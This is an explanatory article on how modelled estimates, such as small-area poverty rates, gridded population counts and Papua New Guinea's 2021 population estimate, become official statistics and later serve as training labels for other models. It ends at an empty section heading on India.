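# Model-generated estimates that become official statistics and then train later models

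## How an estimate becomes an official figure and then a training label

An official statistic is a figure that a government statistical body, or an international body with that role, publishes as the figure of record. Official statistics cover population, poverty, harvests and land cover, but for many places nobody measured these things and the published figure is an estimate from a statistical model. Researchers can then use that figure to train or test another model, and any error in it can pass into the new model as though it were a fact.

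A hypothetical district has 200,000 people. The country's last census, a count meant to reach every household, is eleven years old and collected no data on income. A more recent household survey, which interviews a random sample, collected data on spending, but it reached only twelve households in the district. Five of the twelve fall below the poverty line, so the direct estimate (one computed only from the people, farms or places surveyed in the area itself) is 42 per cent. Its margin of error is about 28 points either way, which is too wide for planning a welfare budget.

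So the statistical office fits a model that relates the poverty rate to covariates in districts where the survey reached many households. Covariates are the variables a model uses to make its prediction, such as night-time light or distance to a paved road. The office then enters this district's covariates into the model and gets 38 per cent. This is a model-based estimate, and the office could have produced it even if no interviewer had visited the district. Suppose the true rate, which nobody knows, is 46 per cent. The office prints 38 in a table of all districts, in the same column as figures based on hundreds of interviews.

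Five years later, a research team wants to predict poverty from satellite photographs. It downloads the table and pairs the images of each district with the published rate. Each rate is now a label, the value the team trains its model to reproduce for a given input. Together, the rates serve as ground truth, the values the team treats as correct in training or testing, whether or not anyone measured them. In this district, the true rate is 46, but a model that outputs the published 38 gets a perfect score and one that outputs 46 is penalized for an 8-point error.

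Inference can enter even earlier. If one of the twelve households had refused to state its spending, the office might have filled the blank with the average for families of the same size. Statisticians call this imputation, which means filling in a missing value with one inferred from other data. The "direct" estimate would then also include a small amount of modelling.

### The loop

The district's number went through four steps.

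1. A model fills a gap where measurement is thin or absent.
2. An agency publishes the value as an official statistic.
3. The value loses its provenance, the record of how someone obtained it: whether by measurement, imputation or modelling, and from what data. The table may omit this, or a footnote may give it and the person downloading the file may ignore the footnote.
4. Someone trains or tests a successor model on the value. A successor model is any later model whose labels, covariates or test data include an earlier model's published output.

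The loop closes when an agency publishes the successor's output, so that a third model can train on it. New measurement interrupts the loop. If interviewers survey 400 households in the district, they will get a figure near 46 whatever the models predicted, although the old table may stay in circulation for years. The process is related to model collapse, in which models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier ones lose accuracy or variety. The four steps only describe how the loop works, and establishing whether a particular figure has gone through all of them requires checking that figure's records.

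Labels can be copied through several datasets after they are collected. *SustainBench* (2021), a collection of test problems for machine learning, drew its labels for poverty, health, education, water and sanitation from a pool of 179 surveys in 56 countries, all from the Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS), a programme of national household surveys in poorer countries. A later benchmark, described in *Geospatial Foundation Models to Enable Progress on Sustainable Development Goals* (2025), then took its wealth labels from *SustainBench*. They cover 86,936 survey clusters in 48 countries, each cluster roughly a village or neighbourhood. These labels come from real interviews, so copying them is not an example of the loop. But information about the data still has to be passed on with each copy. To protect respondents, the DHS programme shifts the published position of each cluster at random,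 by up to 2 kilometres in towns and 10 in the countryside, as *Leveraging Compact Satellite Embeddings and Graph Neural Networks for Large-Scale Poverty Mapping* (2025) explains. Anyone who matches such a label to a satellite image needs to know that the image may show the wrong village.

Data called "ground truth" can also be inaccurate. *Leveraging ChatGPT's Multimodal Vision Capabilities to Rank Satellite Images by Poverty Level* (2025) uses the term for a Tanzanian survey of 12,563 households, but warns that such data often have measurement error, sampling bias and dates that don't match those of the images.

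### Why agencies model more

Statistical offices have been under pressure for two decades to produce more detailed figures, sooner and for less money, while survey interviews have become harder to get. The best-documented case is the UK's Labour Force Survey, the main source for the country's employment and unemployment rates. According to London Datastore's *London Labour Market Update* (2023), about 130,000 people answered it in 2001, a response rate of 70 per cent. By 2019 those figures had fallen to 84,000 and 39 per cent, and by April to June 2023 to 53,000 and 15 per cent.

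That autumn the Office for National Statistics (ONS) suspended its survey-based labour market figures. In their place ONS (2023) published experimental headline estimates which, from May to July 2023 onwards, followed the growth rates in employers' payroll tax records and the count of people claiming unemployment-related benefits. This is a very simple model, which assumes that employment as the survey would have measured it grew at the same rate as employment in the payroll records. The substitute figures were close to the earlier ones, but they no longer included people's reasons for not working, and the statistics regulator said that ONS should have explained the change better, according to Reuters' *UK regulator raises concerns about labour data quality*.

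The survey returned in February 2024 without its accreditation as an official statistic of assured quality, and it has since partly recovered. ONS reported that 25.5 per cent of eligible UK households responded in January to March 2026. ONS is also running a replacement survey in parallel. According to *Update report Labour Force Survey Transformation* (2026), from the UK regulator, the Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR), one half of the new design samples around 90,000 households a quarter to collect wider social and local information. The number of households sampled for local detail gives some idea of why an office might prefer to use a model.

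Poorer countries face the same problem with less money. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Poverty Mapping*, put the cost of one Demographic and Health Survey (DHS) in one country at $1.5 million to $2 million. They also cite a 2015 World Bank assessment that found censuses and surveys inadequate for monitoring poverty in more than a third of low- and middle-income countries. Surveys tend to be sparsest where deprivation is worst. Governments also want to find pockets of poverty well below the national scale, but a survey designed to produce accurate national figures usually has too few interviews to produce accurate figures for a district. The choice is then between a modelled estimate and no figure at all. The same choice arises for population, as in Papua New Guinea, where statisticians used satellite images and surveys to estimate how many people there were.

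In February 2025 the Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS) programme, the main supplier of interviews, lost its main funder. The programme had run more than 400 surveys in over 90 countries since 1984, mostly with money from the US Agency for International Development. The Trump administration terminated a $236.8 million contract that was to run from 2024 to 2029, which halted over two dozen active surveys, according to Devex's *Demographic and Health Surveys reemerge with Gates funds after Trump cut*. For a time new researchers could not register to download the existing data, according to King's *Demographic and Health Survey (DHS) Data Again Available to New Users*.

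The programme survives in reduced form. The DHS Program reports interim funding for some of its services and a three-year emergency grant from the Gates Foundation, which began in July 2025. *Charting a Path Forward for the Demographic and Health Surveys Program* (2026), the Population Reference Bureau's report on a meeting held that May, is the fullest recent account. Fifteen surveys were under way, and six new datasets had come out in the previous six months. The scope was narrower than before 2025, and some countries were still looking for money. The Gates grant totals $39 million and ends in 2028. A United Nations task force plans to report in March 2027 on long-term arrangements, which are still undecided.

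This interruption matters for the loop because DHS interviews have been the standard source of labels for satellite poverty maps, and because they provide fresh measurements that can show a model to be wrong. *Leveraging Compact Satellite Embeddings* uses 37 of the surveys in 25 African countries, and Zheng, Higuera-Mendieta and colleagues (2026) trained the Africa-wide model in *A satellite foundation model for improved wealth monitoring* on data from 34 countries. With fewer interviews, map-makers will have to use older labels or find substitutes, and published estimates are the obvious substitute. That published estimates will fill this gap is an inference from how people build these maps, and no one has measured the effect.

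The DHS is not the only survey in trouble. For *A Rapid Assessment of Impact and Resilience on National Statistical Systems* (2025), the Task Force on Sustainable Demographic and Health Statistics through Surveys surveyed statistical offices in 130 low- and middle-income countries. Of the 65 that gave usable answers, 45 had lost funding since January 2025. The cuts affected 181 surveys, of which about one in six was cancelled and three in ten were delayed. Just over half of the 45 offices had begun or were planning to make more use of administrative records and other non-traditional data over the next five to ten years. A third of the 45 also said the cuts had severely affected their work on innovation and modernisation, so the offices with the most reason to model may have the least capacity to do it well. Only about half of the offices replied, and the task force treats the results as indicative.

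### Modelled, measured and mixed

A modelled figure can still be a good one. *Streamlining business functions in official statistical production with Machine Learning* (Barragán, Pérez-Bote and colleagues, 2025), from Spain's statistical office, explains the trade-off. An estimate that relies only on the known rules by which a sample was drawn is valid by construction. An estimate that relies on an assumed model is often more accurate, but it may be invalid if the model is wrong. The paper reports a simulation that used a deliberately wrong model. Each of 1,000 units had a value that depended on two variables, the sample held 100 units, and the model used only one of the variables. Its average squared error in estimating the population total was still less than half that of the standard survey estimate. The result is encouraging, but the sample came from the same population whose total was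 being estimated, whereas a district without interviews has no sample of its own.

The alternative to a model may also be an old count that is no longer accurate. Zheng and colleagues compared household wealth, measured by possessions, in successive censuses about ten years apart. They used R², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for a prediction no better than assigning every place the average. The earlier census predicted the later one with an R² of 0.42 in Malawi and −0.71 in Mozambique, so in Mozambique the old census was a worse guide than the new national average alone. Their satellite model, trained on labels from the later census, scored 0.85 in Malawi and 0.73 in Mozambique. Those current labels gave the model an advantage, but the results still show that an outdated measurement isn't automatically better than a current estimate.

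For the Labour Force Survey, ONS interviews each household up to five times, three months apart. If ONS cannot reach a household that answered last time, it may impute the new answers by carrying the previous ones forward. In January to March 2026, interviewers obtained answers for 68,845 people, while the dataset held records for 80,078, so about one record in seven was imputed. In its later review of the survey's quality, ONS (2026) gives the larger number as the count of "responses" and notes that it includes imputation.

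In May 2026 the survey missed around 1,200 household interviews because of a scheduling mistake. Imputation replaced the missing responses, so the dataset stayed at about 80,000 people. Writing for ONS, Benford (2026) warned in *Learning from an operational issue temporarily impacting LFS data* that this would probably dampen measured changes between periods. When a person's old answers are carried forward, the data cannot show that they have changed jobs.

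ONS then tested how much the extra imputation had distorted its estimates. It took earlier periods without the fault, picked respondents who resembled those likely to go missing, replaced their real answers with their previous ones, and recalculated the results. It did this 10,000 times for each of three periods. The rates of employment, unemployment and inactivity rarely moved by more than 0.1 percentage points, so the imputed records did very little damage to these headline rates. They would be much worse for training a model to predict who loses a job, and ONS leaves the additional carried-forward records out of the dataset that follows people from one quarter to the next. The test could only use people who had answered, so it provides no information about households that never respond.

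Those households are also a problem for the measured figures. When ONS linked survey records to payroll tax data in research published in September 2026, employees appeared to be under-represented among respondents in 2019, over-represented from mid-2020 to the end of 2021, and under-represented again afterwards. A direct estimate can change because the mix of respondents has changed. The payroll link might correct for this, but McKeown and Ayoubkhani (2026), in *Building a clearer picture of the labour market*, say more work is needed before ONS can decide whether to use it in official figures.

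In 2025, someone used the UK's Freedom of Information Act to ask ONS for a complete list of its datasets that came from models and not directly from surveys, censuses or other primary sources, along with the date of each switch and any plan to switch back. ONS did not supply a list. It replied that the distinction "is not, in practice, clear cut", because many statistics derive from both, and modelling and estimation are an integral part of producing all of them. For example, the tables used to set the estimated size of the UK economy cross 112 products with 112 industries and draw on more than 10,000 time series, with imputation wherever data are missing or inconsistent. ONS pointed to its published notes on methods and suggested asking about a single series over a short period.

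A published employment rate computed from 68,845 interviewed people and 11,233 imputed ones is partly measured and partly modelled, so calling it just one or the other would mislead. The distinction is much clearer in the individual records. For each person in the Labour Force Survey file, ONS knows whether an interviewer obtained an answer that quarter, so it can count the imputed records, or remove some of them and see what changes. Someone who downloads only the finished rate to use as a training label can't do either.

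## Population counts estimated from satellite images and surveys

Census offices count people by village, ward or district, but planners often want finer figures, such as the number of people within an hour's walk of a clinic. Researchers supply these as gridded data, a map that divides a country into squares, usually 100 metres or 1 kilometre across, with an estimated number of people in each. A top-down model spreads a census total over the squares. A bottom-up model uses recent full counts of small areas to estimate the population elsewhere, so it can produce a national total for a country that has no usable census.

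### Spreading a census total over a grid

Suppose a census found 10,000 people in a district. A top-down model gives each square a weight, meant to reflect how many people are likely to live there, and shares out the total:

people in a square = district total × (weight of the square ÷ sum of all the weights in the district)

If a district's census count is 10,000, a grid square with 2 per cent of the district's total weight gets 200 people. The simplest weight is land area. GHS-POP, a grid from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, uses building volume. WorldPop, a research group at the University of Southampton, sets the weights for its global grid with a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, using a large set of covariates. Bad weights put people in the wrong squares, but the squares still add up to 10,000. If the census missed 2,000 people, changing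 the weights can't correct the total.

Errors in where these grids place people tend to depend on how urban an area is. *Scaling and Population Loss in Mexican Urban Centres* (2025) reports that GHS-POP placed too many people in the centres of Mexican cities and too few in their outskirts. *How accurate are WorldPop-Global-Unconstrained gridded population data at the cell-level?* tested WorldPop's grid against a simulated population in Khomas, Namibia, for which the researchers knew where everyone lived. The grid's accuracy differed greatly between urban and rural areas. Old or inaccurate census inputs seemed to explain little of the error in individual squares, which suggests that a new census alone would not fix it.

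### Checking the grids against flooded valleys

Top-down grids are hard to check because the census, the natural benchmark, is also their main input. In *Global gridded population datasets systematically underrepresent rural population*, Láng-Ritter, Keskinen and Tenkanen (2025) instead used resettlement counts from 307 dams in 35 countries. Before a large dam floods a valley, surveyors usually work out how many people will have to move, and national authorities report the number to the International Commission on Large Dams. The researchers laid each reservoir's outline over the available grids for a year five to nine years before the dam's completion and added up the people inside. Because the outlines were on average 18.8 per cent smaller than the reservoirs' reported areas, they multiplied the result by 1.23.

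All five grids undercounted the people resettled: WorldPop by 53 per cent, GWP by 65, GRUMP by 67, LandScan by 68 and GHS-POP by 84. GHS-POP showed almost nobody in several valleys that more than 1,000 people had to leave. The maps improved with time, and WorldPop's shortfall fell from about 80 per cent for 2000 to 32 per cent for 2010. Láng-Ritter and colleagues suspected that the censuses were incomplete, and asked whether estimates of the world's population miss a significant number of people.

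In their December 2025 *Reply to* the dam study, Uhl, Thomson and colleagues, who make the grids, argue that the grids misplace people rather than omit them. Their models treat lakes and rivers as unchanging, so a square that is now under water may be given no people even on a map of the years before the flood. The models also leave out buildings that have since disappeared. The reply estimates that these errors affect less than 2 per cent of the world's rural population. WorldPop's *Global population data experts refute claims of systematic rural underrepresentation* adds that the differences between datasets largely disappear if the comparison extends five kilometres beyond the reservoirs. That is weak evidence of accuracy, because grids that all rely on censuses could agree with one another and still all be too low.

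Koebe, Letouzé and colleagues (2026), in *Billions uncounted?*, point out that, taken literally, the result would mean that 1 to 2.6 billion people are missing from the world total. They also question the timing of the maps, because residents may have left before the map date. At the Brombachsee, a German reservoir, the authorities bought up the settlements early in a project that took almost 30 years. Láng-Ritter and colleagues had repeated their test with maps from 10 to 14 years before completion and considered the result robust. Of the 307 sites, 203 are in China. Without them, GRUMP's shortfall drops from 67 to 12 per cent and WorldPop's rises from 53 to 71, so the test is a poor guide to which grid is best. Another objection is that percentage errors look huge where only a dozen people lived. This applies to the study's measure of scatter but not to its headline figures, which compare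 totals across all the sites.

The dam study is good evidence that these grids were unreliable for particular valleys between 1975 and 2010, but much weaker evidence that half of the world's rural people are missing from the totals. People in hilly country often live on the valley floor, so a grid that spreads a district's population evenly will show too few people there and too many on the slopes, even if the district total is right. These errors still affect models trained on individual squares, because each misplaced person makes one square's label too low and another's too high.

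### Estimating people from buildings

Bottom-up models estimate population without a census total. WorldPop credits its method to Wardrop and colleagues' *Spatially disaggregated population estimates in the absence of national population and housing census data* (2018) and Leasure and colleagues' *National population mapping from sparse survey data* (2020), which dealt with Nigeria. Fieldworkers count everyone in a sample of small areas, and software finds the buildings in satellite images of the whole country. For each sampled area, the modellers divide the number of people by the number of buildings. They then model how that density varies with covariates such as slope or distance to a road, predict the density everywhere else, and multiply it by the number of buildings there.

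If a sampled village has 240 people and 60 buildings, its density is 4 people per building. If the model predicts 4.4 for an unvisited village with 50 buildings, the estimate is 220 people. The model is usually Bayesian and hierarchical. It lets density vary by region and type of settlement, so that estimates for places with little data also use data from similar places, and it gives a range of probable values with each estimate. Unlike the estimates in a top-down grid, these don't have to add up to a fixed total, so if predicted densities are 10 per cent too high everywhere, the national population estimate is also 10 per cent too high.

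A statistical office can limit this risk by using the model only where it has no count. During Burkina Faso's 2019 census, insecurity kept enumerators out of parts of the country, and a model supplied figures for the areas they couldn't reach (Darin et al., *La population vue du ciel*, 2022). The census used the actual count everywhere else, so an error in the model could affect only the areas it filled. But a model is also most likely to be wrong in those areas. People fleeing armed conflict leave buildings empty or crowd into relatives' homes, so the number of people per building in peaceful districts may be a poor guide to the number there.

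### Papua New Guinea's model

Papua New Guinea's 2011 census counted 7,275,324 people, but in 2017 the statistical office had to explain to the cabinet why that census had failed, according to Bourke and Allen (2021) in *Estimating the population of Papua New Guinea in 2020*. Bourke and Allen instead used the 2000 census, which has a better reputation, to project a population of 8.8 to 9.6 million for 2020. The government postponed the next census because of the pandemic, first to 2021 and then to 2024. WorldPop worked with the statistical office and the United Nations Population Fund to produce figures that its *Intercensal modelled population estimates for Papua New Guinea* describes as interim estimates for use until the next census.

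WorldPop's *Modelled Population Estimates for Papua New Guinea, version 1.0* (2023) covers the country's 32,100 census units, the smallest areas for which a count is organised. Rotarians Against Malaria, a charity that lists the members of each household before handing out mosquito nets, supplied counts from 2019 to 2021 for 15,468 units. The statistical office had listed the residents of 1,959 urban units in 2021. In the 524 units that appeared in both sources, the counts differed but neither source was consistently higher, so the team used the average. Together the sources covered 16,903 units, and the model predicted the populations of the other 15,197, or 47 per cent.

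The building data came from Planet, a satellite company, whose neural network scores each spot in an image by how likely it is to be a building. Planet had trained it on about 4,000 hand-labelled images. The team added up the scores in each census unit to get its "building intensity", a proxy for the number of buildings. When they compared it with the surveys, they found forested areas with far more people than the mapped buildings could account for, because trees were hiding the houses.

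Houses hidden by trees can make a population estimate too high. Suppose a forest village has 300 people in 60 houses, but only 20 of the houses are visible from above. The data then show 15 people per visible house, when the true average is 5 per house. If a model applies that ratio of 15 to a similar village in a clearing, with 40 visible houses, it predicts 600 people instead of 200.

WorldPop therefore used a model with two stages. The first predicts the building intensity of each unit, and the second uses this prediction to estimate the population:

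Stage one: log(Bᵢ) ~ Normal(mᵢ, σ²)

Stage two: Yᵢ ~ Poisson(Dᵢ × B̂ᵢ)

Here Bᵢ is the building intensity from Planet's data in unit i. Its logarithm varies around a mean mᵢ, which depends on 13 covariates, the type of settlement, the province and the unit's location. B̂ᵢ is the intensity that stage one predicts. Yᵢ, the number of people, follows a Poisson distribution with mean Dᵢ × B̂ᵢ, where Dᵢ is the number of people per unit of building intensity. Stage two estimates Dᵢ from 15 covariates and similar local effects, and the final estimate for each unit is this predicted density times B̂ᵢ.

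B̂ᵢ is one model's prediction of another model's output. Stage one uses Planet's scores as labels, just as a successor model uses published estimates, but within a single project and before publication. If trees hide the houses in one village but not in similar villages nearby, stage one's prediction will raise that village's low value. If trees hide houses across a whole region, stage one has only low values to fit there, so its prediction will probably be low as well.

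Nnanatu, Bonnie and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating small area population from health intervention campaign surveys and partially observed settlement data*, tested the method on simulated data with a known population. They deleted some buildings and compared the two-stage model with an ordinary one that assumes the building data are correct. The two-stage model cut the relative error by 32 to 73 per cent. However, they deleted the buildings at random, and the buildings that forest hides from satellites are not a random sample.

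They also fitted the model to 80 per cent of the real observations and tested it on the rest. The correlation between predicted and observed densities was about 0.86, almost the same as with the ordinary model. The average error in density fell from 0.67 to 0.007, but the two models divide people by different measures of building intensity, so some of that fall may only be a change of scale. The test covered only places that surveyors had reached. The charity sometimes skips villages because they are too remote or money is short, and the test doesn't measure how well the model works there.

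The model estimated the national population at about 11.78 million, with a 95 per cent interval of 11.64 to 12.03 million. If the model and its data are right, there is a 95 per cent probability that the true figure lies in that range. The interval is narrow for a country where nobody had counted nearly half of the census units. One reason is that stage two treats the predicted building intensity as exact, so the interval omits the uncertainty from stage one. Nnanatu and colleagues leave this problem to future work. The interval also omits any error shared by the surveys. For example, families may get extra mosquito nets by reporting extra members, and if many did so, the total would be too high but the interval would be no wider. WorldPop itself warned that systematic biases "are most likely to remain".

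### From 17 million to 10.2 million

The public first saw a much higher figure in 2022, when someone leaked a UNFPA report that put the population at 17 million. The government was using 9.4 million. In the report, the higher count reduced income per person from 7,110 to 3,896 kina a year. Prime Minister James Marape called the figure "an assumption" and said the true number was probably between 9 and 11 million, according to The National's *Leaked report of PNG population an assumption, says Marape*. UNFPA's representative said the government was still reviewing the numbers.

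Census officials objected to the method itself, saying that outside the towns, a structure that looks like a house doesn't reliably correspond to a household. *Mapping the Unseen*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, reports this objection and says that the government suppressed the leaked report. It is unclear how 17 million became 11.78 million. Hidden houses may be part of the explanation, since Nnanatu and colleagues say that their ordinary model gave higher estimates than the two-stage model in most provinces. However, they don't mention the leaked figure.

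The revised estimate became official in July 2023. *National Population Estimate 2021*, from Papua New Guinea's National Statistical Office, gives the population as 11,781,559. The booklet says that the estimate comes from surveys and satellite data, that its accuracy varies between the national and local levels, and that it doesn't replace a census. It leaves out the uncertainty interval, although WorldPop's data files include one for every area.

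Two months later the PNG National Statistical Office published *Population Projections 2024-2050* (2023), which started from the modelled figure, combined it with birth, death and migration data from the 2011 census and later surveys, and predicted 20 million people by 2045. The series in the booklet of the same name begins at 13.25 million and ends at 21.70 million. One official estimate thus became the input to another, though through demographic arithmetic rather than machine learning. John Igitoi, the national statistician, expected the 2024 census to "put to rest population estimates", The National reported in *Census will put to rest estimates, says Igitoi* (2024).

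Papua New Guinea's 2024 census counted 10,185,363 people (PNG National Statistical Office, *2024 National Population Census Final Figures*, 2025). The modelled estimate for 2021 was 11.78 million, 16 per cent higher, and the gap is wider after allowing for population growth between 2021 and 2024. At 2.6 per cent a year, the average growth rate between the last two censuses, the 2021 estimate implies a population of 12.7 million in 2024, 25 per cent above the count.

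The gap is very uneven across the country:

| Region | Model, 2021 | Census, 2024 | Model above census |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlands | 4.57 million | 3.63 million | 26% |
| Islands | 1.76 million | 1.48 million | 19% |
| Momase (northern mainland) | 3.04 million | 2.75 million | 10% |
| Southern | 2.41 million | 2.32 million | 4% |
| Whole country | 11.78 million | 10.19 million | 16% |

Nearly three-fifths of the difference is in the Highlands, where the gap is about 940,000 people. Migration to Port Moresby, the capital, could account for some of that gap, but the census counted only 757,000 people in the whole city. Either the model's estimate for the Highlands was far too high, or the census missed a great many people there, or both.

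### Was the census complete?

The census would have to have missed one person in five to be consistent with the model's 12.7 million. Even if the population hadn't grown since 2021, the census would have to have missed about one in eight for the true population to reach the bottom of the model's interval. Errors of this size happen. Láng-Ritter and colleagues cite Paraguay's 2012 census, which may have missed a quarter of the population.

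The PNG census probably missed people. Officials planned to finish counting in two weeks, but it went on from June to October. In July, during a "mop-up" exercise in Port Moresby, Tingkeo (2024) reported complaints from residents that no enumerator had visited them. Radio Free Asia's *PNG census woes deepen as unpaid enumerators withhold data* describes a pay dispute and a census run on 153 million kina instead of the forecast 300 million. Michael Kabuni, a PNG academic quoted in RNZ's *Papua New Guinea's population surpasses 10 million, census data reveals*, argued that the census fell short of United Nations standards.

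Papua New Guinea's National Statistical Office says it visited and successfully counted every province. However, its *Papua New Guinea 2024 Population Census* (2025), a presentation from October of that year, lists remoteness, security, weather and poor infrastructure as obstacles to coverage, and an evaluation of the census was still among the next steps. The final figures came out with no estimate of how many people the count had missed. Statisticians usually get this estimate from a post-enumeration survey, which independently recounts a sample of areas.

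Older censuses offer a rough check. Bourke and Allen started from the 5.19 million people counted in 2000 and applied growth of 2.7 or 3.1 per cent a year. Extended to 2024, their method gives 9.8 or 10.8 million, and the new count falls between the two. To reach the model's 11.78 million by 2021, the population would have had to grow about 4 per cent a year from 2000, and no period between censuses since 1966 shows growth above 3.2 per cent. This favours the census, but not decisively, because enumerators may have missed the same villages in 2000 and 2024. Bourke and Allen also mention counts that provincial authorities made in 2016 to plan food aid. After allowing for growth, the count in Milne Bay was close to the 2011 census, while in Western Province the census appeared to have been far too low.

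The model's estimate was probably too high, but nobody can say by how much until someone measures the undercount. The true figure could well lie between the estimate and the count. The model's interval seems hard to defend, because the population would have to be at least 11.64 million for the interval to be right even for 2021.

UNFPA, which had helped to produce the modelled estimate, accepted the new count. In *10 million Population confirmed for Papua New Guinea* (2025), it congratulated the government on the census and did not mention the earlier figure. The statistical office has continued to publish results and launched a report on the provinces in November 2026, according to *NSO Releases 2024 Provincial Census Figures Report* (Dumavi, 2026). Yet in July 2026 UNFPA's website still offered the 2023 projections, which start about 3 million people above the census count, with no notice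 that they had been withdrawn or revised.

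## Poverty rates and crop yields estimated by models

Papua New Guinea's model estimated the population of places nobody had counted. For poverty, statistical offices often have some interviews in a district, but too few for a reliable estimate, so they publish a weighted average of the survey estimate and a model's prediction. A formula sets the weights, and the survey's weight can be small.

### Mixing a survey with a model

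The standard formula comes from Robert Fay and Roger Herriot, who in 1979 wanted to estimate income per person in small places in the United States. *Area-level Models for Small Area Estimation*, a chapter of the World Bank's guidelines on poverty mapping, sets out their method in two equations. For each district:

true rate = model prediction + u

direct estimate = true rate + e

Here u is the part of the district's poverty that the covariates don't explain, and e is the sampling error, which comes from interviewing only some of the households. Both average out to zero over many districts. Let M be the variance of u and S the variance of e. (A variance is the square of a standard deviation, so a standard error of 8 points means a variance of 64.)

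The office wants to publish g × direct estimate + (1 − g) × model prediction, with g somewhere between 0 and 1. The error of that mixture is g × e − (1 − g) × u. If u and e are unrelated, the variance of the error is g²S + (1 − g)²M, which is smallest when gS = (1 − g)M. Solving for g gives

g = M ÷ (M + S)

Suppose a survey puts a district's poverty rate at 30 per cent with a standard error of 8 points, while the model predicts 20 per cent with a standard deviation of 4 points. Then the model's variance M is 16, the survey's variance S is 64, and the survey's weight g is 16 ÷ 80, or 0.2. The published rate is 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 20 = 22 per cent, with the model's prediction given four times the weight of the survey's estimate. If more interviews had cut the survey's standard error to 2 points, g would be 0.8 and the office would publish 28 per cent. With no interviews, it would publish the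 model's prediction of 20 per cent.

The mixture has a standard error of about 3.6 points, much lower than the survey's 8. But this is an average over many districts, and it can be badly wrong for one of them. Suppose the true rate in this district is 30 per cent, because something the covariates don't capture, such as a closed mine, has made it poorer than it looks. If the office repeated the survey many times, the published figure would average 22. Its typical error would be slightly more than 8 points, no better than that of the survey alone. The World Bank chapter says that the method's usual error estimate is about right if the model holds, but not necessarily for a given area. The formula pulls each district towards the rate that is normal for districts with similar covariates. This is a form of shrinkage, the tendency of predictions to lie closer to the average than the true values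 do.

The office has to estimate M from the data, and it treats S as known even though S comes from the same small sample as the direct estimate. If none of the twelve households sampled in a district is poor, the calculated sampling variance is zero. The formula would then set g to 1, and the district's estimate would depend entirely on one of the weakest samples in the country. In such districts the office has to get S in some other way or leave the direct estimate out. A straight-line model can also predict a negative poverty rate, and the guidelines advise against using those estimates.

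### County poverty in the United States

The U.S. Census Bureau has used the Fay–Herriot method since the 1990s for its Small Area Income and Poverty Estimates (SAIPE). The latest edition, announced in January 2026, gives 2024 figures for 3,143 counties and 13,126 school districts (U.S. Census Bureau, *Census Bureau Releases Small Area Income and Poverty Estimates*, 2026). The Department of Education uses these estimates to distribute Title I money, federal funding for districts with many children from low-income families.

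The bureau's American Community Survey samples over three million addresses a year, but the bureau publishes direct one-year estimates mainly for counties with more than 65,000 people. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Estimation Strategy*, these are about 26 per cent of counties and hold roughly 85 per cent of the population. The bureau needs the model to produce estimates for the remaining counties.

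U.S. Census Bureau's *2010 - 2024 County-Level Estimation Details* explains how the county model works. It predicts the number of people in poverty from five covariates:

- the number of people on tax returns with incomes below the poverty threshold
- the number receiving food assistance in July of the previous year
- the estimated population
- the total number of people on tax returns
- the number in poverty according to the 2000 census

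The labels are the survey's one-year estimates, including those for small counties that the bureau considers too imprecise to publish. All variables are in logarithms because the number of poor people in a county ranges from almost none to more than a million, and the largest counties would otherwise dominate the fit.

The bureau then combines the prediction with the county's direct estimate, giving the direct estimate the weight g. It does this in logarithms too, so the result differs slightly from an ordinary weighted average. If the direct estimate is 3,000 poor people, the prediction is 2,000 and g is 0.2, the combined figure is about 2,170 instead of 2,200. If a county's sample contains no poor people, the bureau uses the prediction alone. Finally, the bureau scales the county figures to add up to the state's total, which it has already scaled to match the survey's national total. If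 the county figures add up to 950,000 and the state total is a million, the bureau raises every county's figure by about 5 per cent, including any that were already accurate.

Each published figure comes with a 90 per cent confidence interval, and the survey adds new measurements every year. SAIPE is very good by the standards of this field, but it still builds estimates on other estimates. The bureau says it models the number of poor people rather than the rate because it doesn't know how to judge the quality of its county population estimates. Yet the model uses those population estimates as a covariate, and the published poverty rate also uses one as its denominator.

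School district estimates are a step further removed from the survey interviews than county estimates. The bureau divides each modelled county figure among the school districts using shares derived from five years of survey data and from tax records, much as a top-down population grid divides a census total. As with Papua New Guinea's projections, one modelled official figure is the input to another, but here both come from the same programme, whose staff know exactly where the input came from.

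Countries with far less data use the same method. *District-Level Poverty Estimates in Somalia* (2025), by the World Bank and the Somali National Bureau of Statistics, applies it to the country's 2022 household budget survey. Somalia lacks tax records comparable to those that supply covariates in the United States, so the method may work much less well there.

### Predicting each household's spending

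The World Bank's own poverty maps relied on a different model, which Chris Elbers, Jean Lanjouw and Peter Lanjouw published in 2003. *Small Area Estimation for Poverty Mapping*, another chapter of the guidelines, says that it was the Bank's default for over fifteen years. The model needs a survey and a census from about the same time. The survey records each household's spending and characteristics such as its size or its members' schooling. The census records the same characteristics for every household but has no spending data. Analysts use the survey to estimate how the characteristics relate to spending, then predict spending for every household in the census and count how many fall below the poverty line.

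Analysts have to add random variation to predicted spending before they count poor households. If 100 households each have a predicted spending of $3.30 a day per person and the poverty line is $3, counting the predictions gives no poor households. But if actual spending varies around the prediction with a standard deviation of 60 cents, about 31 of the 100 are poor. Analysts simulate this variation many times and average the results, so they must estimate the spread correctly as well as the mean.

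A separate problem is that an old census can bias the model's estimates. Suppose a household with a metal roof spends $1 a day more per person than an otherwise similar one without. If a ten-year-old census shows metal roofs on 40 per cent of a district's houses, but the share has since risen to 60 per cent, the model will underestimate the district's average spending by 20 cents per person per day. Acero, Molina and Marín (2026) show in *Small area estimation of general indicators in off-census years* that, for a standard version of the model, this bias is the change in each covariate multiplied by that covariate's effect. Interviewing more households in the district does not reduce it. An analyst who calculates the margin of error from the old census will also leave the bias out, so the map will seem more accurate than it is. Acero and colleagues propose replacing the census with a second,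 larger survey from the current year. In their tests, this was clearly better when the census was out of date and almost as good when it wasn't.

Some analysts avoid household census records altogether and predict each household's spending from district averages alone, which are easy to obtain and many of which can come from satellites. Two neighbours in the same district can have very different incomes, but the model has no covariate that distinguishes them, so it has almost no information about how spending varies within the district. *Poverty Mapping in Off-Census Years*, also from the guidelines, reports a simulation in which such a model overestimated poverty with one poverty line and underestimated it in every area with a higher line. In a real application, nobody would know whether the estimate was too high or too low. The chapter advises agencies not to make the map if they can't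 find a method with limited bias and a believable margin of error.

### India's decade without a survey

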